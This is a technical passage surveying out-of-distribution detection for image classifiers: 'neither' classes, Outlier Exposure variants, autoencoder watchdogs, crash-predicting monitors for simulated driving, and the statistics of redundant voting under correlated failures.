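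| Test outliers | Plain softmax | "Neither" output (q) | q × m | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 objects (near) | 60.4 | 72.0 | 55.2 | 54.1 |
| House numbers (far) | 47.9 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Faces (far) | 76.0 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 0.5 |

The "neither" output rejected almost all the house numbers and faces, but it let through more near outliers than a network that had never trained on outliers. The same happened with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the near outliers, where 94% of the near outliers got past the "neither" output and 81% got past plain softmax. In the weapon example, this suggests that training on general-purpose outliers would teach the detector to reject an orange but might do little to help it reject a phone.

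Dhamija and colleagues found in 2018 that the choice of training outliers matters. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits. When the training outliers were letters, the network also learned to reject photographs, but training on photographs did not teach it to reject letters. Letters resemble digits, so rejecting them requires a tight boundary around the digits, which also excludes photographs. A network can separate digits from photographs using much cruder features.

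Their main comparison included an even-spread loss that differs from the Outlier Exposure loss only in its weight. The table shows how many familiar images each network labelled correctly when its threshold let through 1% of the unknown ones.

| Known classes and training outliers | Test outliers | Softmax | "Neither" class | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, with letters | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% |
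| Digits, with letters | Photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, with half of CIFAR-100 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10, with half of CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% |

Both methods improved greatly on softmax for handwriting. The gain was much smaller for photographs of objects, where the system still lost about two thirds of its correct labels. The best version of a further loss function, which also shrinks the network's internal response to outliers, raised the figure in the third row to 43.3%.

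### The case for varied outliers

Defenders of training on outliers reply that the examples need to be varied but don't need to cover every kind of outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the system flags most outliers and few familiar images. The score was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Further classes barely helped. When the datasets were swapped, a CIFAR-100 classifier gained hardly anything from training with the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers.

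The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. Training a house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as outliers made it better at detecting emojis. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the emojis, the share of house numbers it flagged by mistake fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. For a network that recognised 365 types of scene, the average false-alarm rate across many kinds of outlier fell from 63.5% to 28.2%.

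Artificial outliers were less useful. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to familiar images and used them as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest cases but slightly worsened detection of simple ones such as pure noise. A weapon detector would therefore need training images of phones, wallets and tools in people's hands, as well as a broad set of unrelated pictures.

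*Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple way to choose between candidate sets of outliers. The developer runs each set through the original classifier and counts how many outliers it assigns to each known class. If nearly all of them fall into a few classes, the network will learn little from that set about the boundaries of the others. A CIFAR-10 classifier put most house-number images into five of its ten classes but spread CIFAR-100 images more evenly, so Abbasi and colleagues judged CIFAR-100 the better training set.

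A varied but finite sample can protect against objects that nobody thought of, which partly answers the objection. However, in the experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, near outliers still went undetected after training on a very varied collection. A developer who knows which objects are likely to be confused with the known classes can add images of them to the training set. An autoencoder check avoids the sampling problem by learning only from familiar images.

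### Inputs designed to deceive

Abbasi and colleagues also tested their "dustbin" class on images altered to cause errors. They trained it on natural outliers and on blends, each made by averaging two familiar images from different classes. The blends fill the space near the boundary between two classes, where the altered images from many attacks lie.

The experimenters used five known attack methods. In one set of tests, they designed the altered images to fool a separate network without a dustbin class, then tested the protected network on them. The protected network rejected many of these images, although it had never trained on altered images, and correctly classified some of the others. *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks* (2018) argues that this mixture is better than rejecting every altered image, because a correct label is more useful than none.

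These attackers did not know about the defence. When Abbasi and colleagues aimed the attacks directly at the protected network, the attacks often entered the dustbin region before they reached another class. This made the network harder to deceive, but not impossible. An adaptive attacker can treat "neither" as one more label to avoid, and Tramèr's proof is a reason to doubt that the extra class would stop a determined attacker.

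### A test on apple leaves

The experiments from 2018 and 2022 relied mostly on tiny images. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared six approaches on a more practical task, recognising diseases in photographs of apple leaves. The 15,675 images covered four diseases and healthy leaves. The methods that needed outliers for training used 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because they fool standard classifiers. The test outliers were pictures of cars, textures and flowers from other collections.

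One alternative, energy fine-tuning, uses the overall size of the scores, which softmax probabilities don't reflect. Scores of 2 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as scores of 12 and 10, but the energy, −log(Σ exp(zᵢ)), is about −2.1 for the first pair and −12.1 for the second. Fine-tuning lowers the energy for leaves and raises it for outliers.

The table gives the average accuracy over the five leaf classes and the AUROC for each kind of outlier.

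| Method | Leaf accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate yes/no output per class | 94.2% | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| "Neither" class | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Outlier Exposure | 93.6% | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |

The "neither" class was almost perfect. Softmax did worse than guessing on cars and flowers because the network tended to be more confident about them than about leaves. (Shah's text gives softmax 0.58 on flowers instead of 0.415, so the baseline is uncertain.) Cars were about as hard as flowers for most methods, although a person would find cars far easier to tell from a leaf. An image that looks like a far outlier to a developer may therefore not be one for the network.

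Shah treats the "neither" result as an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking, because the method assumes that the outlier distribution is known and labelled before training. This caveat is weaker than it sounds, because none of the cars, textures or flowers in the test came from the training outliers, and Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 outlier pictures.

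The experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from the extra class. The network with the "neither" class also had separate yes/no outputs, which on their own raised the flower score from 0.415 to 0.794 without any outliers in training. It also started from general-purpose weights, whereas the other two methods adjusted a finished leaf classifier. In addition, the test didn't include the outliers most similar to the known classes, such as leaves from another crop or apple leaves with an unknown disease. A network could score 0.999 by learning to separate close-ups of apple leaves from everything else, and still confidently mislabel a new disease.

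### Newer versions of Outlier Exposure

Recent work has tried to improve how the network treats outliers that resemble a known class. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, a school bus should look more like a truck than a cat, but Outlier Exposure trains the network to treat all three as equally likely. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that erasing this relation makes outliers harder to separate from familiar images.

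Their method instead uses a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target. Suppose the network gives the bus a score of 4 for truck and 0 for each animal, which makes the predicted probability of truck 0.96. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 4 lowers that probability to 0.58, but truck is still the most likely class. The network learns the temperature during training.

The table gives the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, in per cent. ImageNet-200 contains larger photographs in 200 classes.

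| Known classes | Outliers | Softmax | "Neither" class | Outlier Exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2 | 22.6 | 19.8 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7 | 14.4 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8 | 30.5 | 30.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7 | 51.1 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.8 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.4 | 34.3 | 35.2 | 33.1 |

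AOE was better than Outlier Exposure in every row, usually by a small margin. The bottom two rows, which cover larger photographs, matter more for safety. In those rows, every method that trained on outliers was only slightly better than softmax, and half of the near outliers still passed. The gains on near outliers in the CIFAR tests may be overstated, because the training outliers and some of the near test outliers came from different classes of the same dataset, Tiny ImageNet.

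*Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa, 2025) studies closely related classes, such as bird species. An earlier variant, MixOE, trains on blends of a familiar image and an outlier, with a target between the true label and an even spread over the classes. Shinohara and colleagues blend the network's scores for the two images instead of their pixels. On birds, this alone raised the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate from 3.5% to 12.8%. Also requiring the blended scores to match the scores of the blended image cut the rate to 0.8%, but accuracy on the known birds was 81.5%, compared with 84.9% for MixOE.

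### The effect on ordinary accuracy

Training on outliers can raise or lower accuracy on the known classes. With a "neither" class, accuracy rose by less than half a point in the CIFAR experiments of Bitterwolf and colleagues and by one point on apple leaves. Wan and colleagues found drops of 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 1.3 on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on ImageNet-200. Abbasi and colleagues report a slight drop in accuracy but fewer wrong labels, because some images that the original network had misclassified were assigned to the "neither" class. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a car that can slow down when the network rejects an image.

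*Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explains how Outlier Exposure can interfere with ordinary learning. If the network gives the orange probabilities of 0.88 for cat and 0.12 for dog, training lowers the cat score but raises the dog score, although the picture contains no dog. Training also pulls the network's internal description of the orange towards the space between the two classes. On the way, that description can end up among those of real cats or dogs, and the network then has to give different answers to similar descriptions. Wu and colleagues instead push each outlier away from the nearest class. They report 96.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this method, compared with 95.11% with ordinary training.

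The number of outliers matters too. According to *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning* (2018), a dustbin class much larger than the others increases errors on new images, while a very small one gives little protection.

### When a pedestrian falls into "neither"

An average over thousands of test images can hide the most dangerous false rejections. Suppose a person crosses the road in an inflatable costume, and no one in the training set wore anything similar. The network gives "neither" 0.65, "pedestrian" 0.30 and "bag" 0.05. If the software handles "neither" like a detector's background class, it discards the object and the car keeps driving.

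Based on the probabilities, the car should slow down even though "neither" is the top label. With the costs from the bag example, and assuming that an unknown object has the same costs as a bag, the expected cost is 300 for continuing, 7 for hard braking and 2.2 for slowing down. The car may also need to slow down when the pedestrian probability is close to zero, because that probability is least reliable for people unlike those in the training set. An unknown object, such as a fallen load or a large animal, can also be dangerous itself.

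The choice of outliers can make this error more likely. Large photo collections often contain people in the background, and if a developer uses such pictures as outliers for a pedestrian classifier, the network learns to label some people "neither". Experimenters remove the overlap where they can. For example, Abbasi and colleagues removed the vehicle classes from CIFAR-100 before using it with CIFAR-10, which already includes cars and trucks. Their blended images pose a similar risk on the road. A blend of a pedestrian and a cyclist is meant to go in the dustbin, but a person walking a bicycle may look much like such a blend.

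Training on near outliers involves the same conflict. Labeling statues, mannequins and people on posters as "neither" would teach the network not to mistake them for pedestrians, but it would also move the boundary of "neither" closer to real people who stand still or dress unusually. A weapon detector trained with toy guns and phones as "neither" will raise fewer false alarms but may miss more of the unusual firearms. Developers can measure these missed detections only if they test with rare but genuine members of the known classes as well as outliers.

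## Checking inputs with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input. It trains only on familiar images, so the developer doesn't have to collect outliers. A narrow layer in the middle prevents the network from simply passing every pixel through. An encoder compresses the image into a few numbers, called the code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. To do this well, the network has to use regularities in its training images, such as the smooth strokes of handwriting. An image without those regularities should come out distorted.

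The reconstruction error measures the distortion. For an image x with n pixel values and a copy x̂, the usual version is the mean squared error:

error = (1/n) × Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

The developer sets up the check in four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on the same kind of images as the classifier.
2. Run normal images through it, preferably ones it has not trained on, and record their errors.
3. Choose a threshold that only a small share of those errors exceeds, such as 1%.
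4. In service, withhold the classifier's label whenever the error of a new image exceeds the threshold.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) does the third step by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors. In its example from simulated driving, the fitted curve has an average error of 0.038. A threshold of about 0.056 would flag 5% of normal images, and one of about 0.065 would flag 1%.

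The check never uses the classifier's output. Like feature distance, reconstruction error measures whether the image resembles the training data, not whether the label is right. Even a perfect test of familiarity would reject some correct labels and accept some wrong ones, because a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

### The watchdog

Bui and Marks (2020) call this arrangement a watchdog in *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers*. They prefer it to a "neither" class because of the sampling problem.

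An autoencoder trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, was tested on new digits and on small pictures of clothing in the same format. Its average error was about 2.4 for digits and 7.9 for clothing. This error is the square root of the summed squared differences between an image and its reconstruction, and it can range from 0 to 28. As mean squared error, the error for clothing was roughly 11 times that for digits.

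The test is easy because a digit is a few thin strokes on an empty background, while a coat or a shirt fills much of the picture. Even a count of bright pixels would probably separate many of them. Letters would have been harder because they are made of the same kind of strokes. Dhamija and colleagues had already found that a digit reader can learn to reject photographs without learning to reject letters.

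In *Cascade Watchdog* (Amigo, Bui and colleagues, 2021), a similar autoencoder missed 653 of 10,000 clothing images. To catch more of them, Amigo and colleagues added a second network, which learned to tell real digits from artificial images near the autoencoder's threshold. On average, it caught 40% of the missed images without flagging any digits, or 77% when set to flag 3% of digits. The higher figure would raise the share of clothing images caught from about 93.5% to about 98.5%, although results varied considerably between runs. This second network is in effect a "neither" class trained on artificial near outliers. The clothing images that got past both networks had angles, ovals and strokes like those in digits.

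*Symbiotic Hybrid Neural Network Watchdog For Outlier Detection* (Bui and Marks, 2021) combines the watchdog with the classifier. They share an encoder, whose output goes to both a decoder and the layers that choose the label. The developer sets the weight of each task in training. With equal weights, accuracy on digits was 98.43%, against 98.81% for a separate classifier, and the average reconstruction errors were 2.0 for digits and 6.7 for clothing. The separate autoencoder had a wider gap, with errors of 1.0 and 6.9.

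According to the abstract, the joined version performs better than the separate one, but according to the conclusion, their classification performance is closely matched. The joined version is clearly faster. On a graphics processor, the joined network with equal weights processed 20,000 images in 0.97 seconds, compared with 1.51 seconds for two separate networks.

### Predicting crashes in simulated driving

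Stocco and colleagues ran a more demanding test of a monitor called SelfOracle. It averages the reconstruction error over several recent images from a car's central camera, so that one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm. The cars' networks turned camera images into steering angles instead of labels, so SelfOracle had to predict crashes and departures from the road, not misclassifications.

The experimenters trained three driving networks in good conditions and ran them on three simulated tracks, first in the same conditions and then with darkness, rain, snow or fog. They divided the recorded drives into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a successful prediction only if it came in a window that ended more than four seconds before the crash or departure.

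The table gives the combined results for the three networks. A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a range of possible codes instead of a single one. The sequence predictor tries to produce the next image from earlier ones. DeepRoad is an older method that doesn't use an autoencoder.

| Monitor | Intended false alarms | Crashes and departures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed conditions |
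|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 77.0% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 55.9% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 72.4% | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| Sequence predictor | 5% | 9.8% | 0% | 0.7% |
| DeepRoad | 5% | 32.7% | 5.4% | 9.7% |

The introduction of the 2019 version lists the 77% detection rate with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but the false alarm rate in the detailed results is 4.6%. If each window lasts three seconds, 4.6% is about one false alarm a minute. The stricter threshold reduces this to about one every 25 minutes, but SelfOracle then misses 44% of the crashes and departures.

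In changed conditions, false alarms were more than twice the intended rate at the looser threshold and five times that rate at the stricter one. This happened because the thresholds were set using normal driving. Light rain makes the images unfamiliar even when the car can still follow the road, so the alarm goes off when there is no danger.

The sequence predictor ranked the windows almost as well as the variational autoencoder, with an AUROC of 0.915 compared with 0.924. However, it predicted fewer than one in ten crashes and departures because the threshold calculated from its errors in normal driving was too high.

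SelfOracle's predictions were nearly as good six seconds before the event as they were closer to it. Stocco and colleagues warn that this may be partly due to the simulation, in which bad weather built up gradually and was present for much of each drive. An alarm could therefore come early without the monitor having detected anything specific to the coming crash.

In another test with simulated images, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on images of a sunny motorway (*Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, 2019). It separated new motorway images from both fog and city streets with a perfect AUROC of 1. Fog and city streets are easy to detect because they change nearly the whole picture. The test didn't include a classifier, so it can't show whether the check would have prevented any errors.

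### Why an autoencoder can copy the wrong things

All these checks rely on the assumption that an autoencoder reconstructs outliers less accurately than normal data. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it minimizes the error only on normal images. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that the assumption is false for linear autoencoders and show that it can fail for the non-linear ones developers use.

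In the simplest case, each input has two pixels, and the training points all lie on the line where both values are equal, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). A linear autoencoder with a single number as its code can copy these points perfectly by storing the average of the two values and outputting it twice.

| Input | Code | Copy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | (2, 2) | 0 |
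| (3, 1) | 2 | (2, 2) | 1 |
| (100, 100) | 100 | (100, 100) | 0 |

The check flags (3, 1), which lies close to the training data, but accepts (100, 100), which is far from all of it. The network has learned the direction in which the training points vary, but not how far along that direction they extend.

The general argument is the same with more dimensions. Take data centred on zero and a code of d numbers. A fully trained linear autoencoder finds the d directions in which the training data vary most. If the columns of a matrix V contain these directions, the copy of an input x (written as a row) is xVVᵀ, the nearest point to x on the flat surface that the directions span. Now choose any code c and let the input be a = cVᵀ. The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix, and

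aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a.

The reconstruction error is zero for every value of c, even though increasing c moves the input arbitrarily far from the training data.

Most modern networks are nonlinear, but many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Past the edge of the training data, there may be no more units that switch on or off. The network then behaves like a linear one, and the same problem can return. Bouman and Heskes found regions with this problem in small experiments with two-dimensional data, although some did not extend indefinitely because the encoder and decoder no longer matched. Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, which makes distant points harder to copy. However, a sigmoid network trained on two clusters of data also had low errors in part of the gap between them.

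### Do images behave the same way?

Pixel values have a fixed range, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. Bouman and Heskes therefore also trained autoencoders on MNIST digits, using a code of only two numbers. This let them decode a grid of codes into images and measure how well the autoencoder copied each image.

For an autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, the search found an image that resembled none of them but had a reconstruction error of 0.014. The lowest error for any training digit was 8.47, about 600 times higher. For an autoencoder trained on 0 and 1, the search found a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 for real digits. No error threshold could reject either image without also rejecting every training digit.

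The experiments show that such images exist, but not how often a camera would encounter one. The experimenters searched for them and generated them with the decoder, which made them likely to be easy to copy. A two-number code also copies real digits poorly, so an outlier could match them without being copied well. The failures did not appear with every choice of digits or every random starting point, and some came and went during training. Bouman and Heskes consider this part of the danger, since a developer with only normal data can't tell which networks will fail. They recommend that developers search an autoencoder for outliers it copies well before relying on it.

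Ordinary images can also get through. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) had already found this in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, where they trained autoencoders on one digit at a time and used the other nine as outliers. The autoencoder trained on the digit 1 detected outliers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The one trained on 8 reached only 0.778, which means that when given a random 8 and a random other digit, it copied the other digit better 22% of the time. This is probably because a network that can draw an 8 can also draw the curves of many other digits.

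The width of the narrow layer also affects how well the check works. For the digit 2, the AUROC was 0.900 when the layer held four numbers but 0.696 when it held 64. A wide layer lets the network copy almost any image, while a very narrow one distorts familiar images as well.

### Adding distance in the code

Denouden and colleagues tried to repair the check by also measuring how unusual the code is. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average training code, adjusted for how much the codes vary in each direction and how they vary together. In the two-pixel example, the training codes 1, 2 and 3 have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The code for (100, 100) is 98 standard deviations from the average, so the modified check rejects it. To combine this distance with the reconstruction error, they divide each by its standard deviation on normal images,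 so that neither dominates, and add the results.

The table gives the AUROC with and without the distance.

| Familiar digit | Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error alone | With code distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.807 | 0.944 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.778 | 0.836 |

The distance usually helped, most of all with wider codes, but it made the narrowest autoencoder for the digit 5 much worse. The improvement was smaller when each method used its best code width. For the digit 5, the result then rose only from 0.920 to 0.944.

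The repair detects only outliers with unusual codes, so it misses any whose codes lie among those of familiar images. It may also make detection worse when there are several familiar classes. If the codes for bags cluster around 0 and those for pedestrians around 4, the average code is 2, so an odd blend of the two with a code of 2 would count as perfectly typical. Denouden and colleagues avoided this problem by training on a single digit, and they left multiple classes to future work.

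### Classifying the copy as well

In *Securing Deep Learning Models with Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection*, Kühne, März and Gühmann (2021) have the classifier label both the original image and the autoencoder's copy, and the system withholds the label if the two answers differ. This method needs no error threshold. It also avoids rejecting every image that looks unfamiliar, because a noisy image passes as long as the noise doesn't change the label.

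They tested the method on MNIST digits with added noise. The table is calculated from their published rates and shows false rejections as a share of all images.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Errors before | Coverage | Selective risk | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 88.4% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 85.7% | 1.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.3 | 9.0% | 77.3% | 1.4% | 14.8% |

At the highest noise level, an ordinary threshold that accepted 90% of the training images rejected every test image. Comparing labels accepted 77% of the test images and reduced the error rate among those from 9.0% to 1.4%. However, it also produces many false rejections. At the lowest noise level, 87% of the labels it withheld were correct.

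The method depends on the classifier not making the same mistake twice. Kühne and colleagues found that it needs about six classes or more, because with few classes two wrong answers often agree by chance. With only "pedestrian" and "bag", they always agree. More classes don't guarantee that the method will work. In a test with recorded pen movements for the ten digits, the experimenters reversed the time order of one of the two coordinates. The system still labelled 60% of the recordings, and 73% of those labels were wrong.

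Comparing labels also does not detect the failure that Bouman and Heskes describe, in which the autoencoder copies an outlier perfectly. The classifier then receives the same image twice and gives the same label both times.

### Newer monitors for driving

Large image models can also help check a car's input. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion for metamorphic testing, which compares a system's behaviour before and after a controlled change to its input. The study reports that its three variants clearly outperform SelfOracle, but it compares them only with SelfOracle's stricter setting. The table adds the looser setting, using the original results for the same driving network.

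| Monitor | Crashes predicted | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Stable Diffusion variant | 71.9% | 15.0% | 0.689 |
| SelfOracle, stricter setting | 54.6% | 5.8% | 0.440 |
| SelfOracle, looser setting | 76.0% | 13.4% | 0.459 |

At the looser setting, SelfOracle predicted more crashes with fewer false alarms. Its F1 is lower because F1 depends on how common crashes are, and its test had more than 11 safe cases for every crash, compared with about 2.4 in the Stable Diffusion test. At the Stable Diffusion test's ratio, SelfOracle's rates would give an F1 of about 0.73. The two tests used different data, so this doesn't prove that SelfOracle is better, but the results don't establish the claimed improvement either.

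DeepRoad, which did poorly in SelfOracle's tests, extracts features from each image with VGG19, a classifier pretrained on a large photo collection. It then measures how far these features are from those of the training images. Its poor result is only weak evidence about newer pretrained models, because DeepRoad reduces the features to three numbers. Stocco and colleagues also had to write their own version because the original code was not available.

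Other recent monitors predict failures directly instead of measuring familiarity. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) describes monitors trained to recognise when a driving model is about to make a large error. For a model that plans the car's path, a monitor using the model's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.868, while one using only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. For a model that maps lanes, the scores were 0.780 with internal features and 0.825 with outputs alone. Adding the internal features to the simpler monitors gave no statistically clear improvement.

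*EvoEye* (2026) combines signals over time from all parts of a simulated driving system. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, its detection rate for dangerous moments was higher than the best competing monitor's by 38 percentage points on motorways and 30 in cities. The median warning came 4.2 seconds ahead on motorways and 2.8 seconds ahead in cities. Neither of these monitors checks camera images for unfamiliar objects, so their scores are not directly comparable with SelfOracle's.

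### Why familiar mistakes get through

An autoencoder trains without labels, so it has no information about where one class ends and another begins. Suppose the classifier labels a pedestrian in an ordinary street scene as a bag. The training set contains many similar images, so the autoencoder reconstructs this one with low error, and the check misses the wrong label. A better autoencoder would not help, because the image does resemble the training data.

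The digit experiments by Kühne and colleagues support this. On clean digits, changing the reconstruction threshold barely changed the error rate among accepted images. The threshold removed digits that were hard to reconstruct, but these were not much more likely to have wrong labels than the rest. This may also be why the autoencoder had the least influence of all the measures SPROUT's adjudicator used for images.

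The check can also accept an image containing an unfamiliar object if the object is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the object covers 1% of the image, it adds at most 0.01 to the mean squared error, even if the autoencoder gets every pixel of the object wrong. In the SelfOracle example, the error of an average image is 0.027 below the 1% threshold, so the check would still accept the image unless the object also made the autoencoder reproduce its surroundings less accurately. A crisps bag in a student's hand could easily be that small in the image from a camera that covers a whole schoolyard.

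A developer can instead run the check on a crop around each detected object, where the bag would fill most of the picture. This makes small unfamiliar objects easier to notice, but only if the detector has found them. A crop of an ordinary pedestrian mislabeled as a bag would still pass.

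## Why redundancy depends on errors being independent

A second judgment, from another network, another sensor or the next image from the same camera, might catch the wrong labels that an autoencoder misses on ordinary-looking objects. This is redundancy, in which a system makes the same decision more than once and compares or combines the results. It helps to the extent that the judgments go wrong on different inputs. If every network mistakes the same pedestrian for a bag, a vote among them will also produce the wrong label.

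### The error rate of a vote

Suppose three classifiers vote and each is wrong with probability p. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that learning that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. The majority is wrong if exactly two classifiers are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three classifiers make errors independently, each with probability p = 0.001, their majority vote is wrong about 3 times in a million, which is more than 300 times lower than the error rate of one classifier. A vote only helps if p is below 0.5. With p = 0.6, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

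The formula counts any two wrong answers as a failure. With more than two classes, however, the wrong answers may differ, leaving no majority, and the system can then use its fallback. Swedish State Railways used such a fallback around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if two separately written signalling programs gave different results.

A car can also brake whenever any of its detectors reports a person. Two independent detectors both miss a person with probability p², or one in a million here, but the car also brakes for either detector's false alarms.

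### Common-cause failures

In a common-cause failure, one condition makes several redundant parts fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In perception, the cause might be glare in a camera that several networks share, or an object missing from all their training sets.

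Suppose each of the three classifiers still has an error rate of 0.001, but a tenth of its errors come from a cause that makes all three give the same wrong label. The shared cause adds 0.0001 to the error rate of the vote. The remaining errors are independent, with a rate of 0.0009 per classifier, and add about 3 × 0.0009², or 0.0000024. The total is about 1 in 10,000, roughly 34 times the rate if all errors were independent.

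Adding more classifiers would hardly help. With five, independent errors would outvote the correct answers less than once in 100 million inputs, but the shared cause would keep the total error rate at 1 in 10,000. To lower that rate, the developer has to remove the shared cause or add a classifier that the cause doesn't affect.

### When some scenes are hard for everyone

Errors can also coincide when the classifiers have no faulty part in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why for computer programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, defined as the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

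P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term on the right is the joint failure rate that independence predicts. The variance is the excess, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. A low average error rate therefore doesn't make errors independent.

The same reasoning applies to two pedestrian detectors. The numbers here are invented.

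| Scenes | Share of scenes | One detector fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All | 100% | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |

If the two detectors failed independently, both would fail together at a rate of 0.0011², or about 0.0000012. The actual rate is about 83 times higher. When one detector has failed, there is a 91% chance that the scene is hard, so the other fails with a probability of about 9% instead of 0.11%. A majority vote among three such detectors has an error rate of 0.00028, only about four times lower than that of a single detector.

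Adding networks to a majority vote can even increase the error rate. Suppose 60% of all networks would miss a person in dark clothes at night. A vote of three misses that person 65% of the time and a vote of five 68%, and the rate approaches 100% as more networks are added. Over all inputs, the error rate of a very large vote approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of all networks fail. Eckhardt and Lee therefore found hypothetical cases in which seven programs did better than either five or nine, and others in which a single program did better than any vote.

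Hardware can behave the same way. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extends a model in which redundant components fail together because their failure rates all rise in the same operating conditions. For example, two identical cameras might both work poorly in heat.

### Deliberately different designs

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that the teams work in similar ways and so find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that must use different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the probability becomes

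P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, but it can also be zero or negative. In theory, two methods with different designs can therefore fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent. This is also the main argument for combining a camera with a sensor that works on a different physical principle.

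In the detector example, suppose each design still finds 1% of scenes hard, but not necessarily the same scenes.

| Share of A's hard scenes that are also hard for B | Both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0001 | 83 times as often |
| 10% | 0.00001 | 8 times as often |
| 1% | 0.0000012 | equally often |
| None | 0.0000002 | about a sixth as often |

Even when the designs share only a tenth of their hard scenes, joint failures are eight times as common as they would be if errors were independent. A developer who replaces one of two similar networks with a very different design may make joint failures much rarer, but could still underestimate their rate by multiplying the two networks' error rates.

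In practice, nobody knows the difficulty functions. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that estimating the difficulty of a single input would take many separately developed programs. This is less of an obstacle for neural networks, since training 50 networks is much cheaper than commissioning 50 programs. But the estimate would apply only to networks trained in similar ways and to the kinds of scene in the test set.

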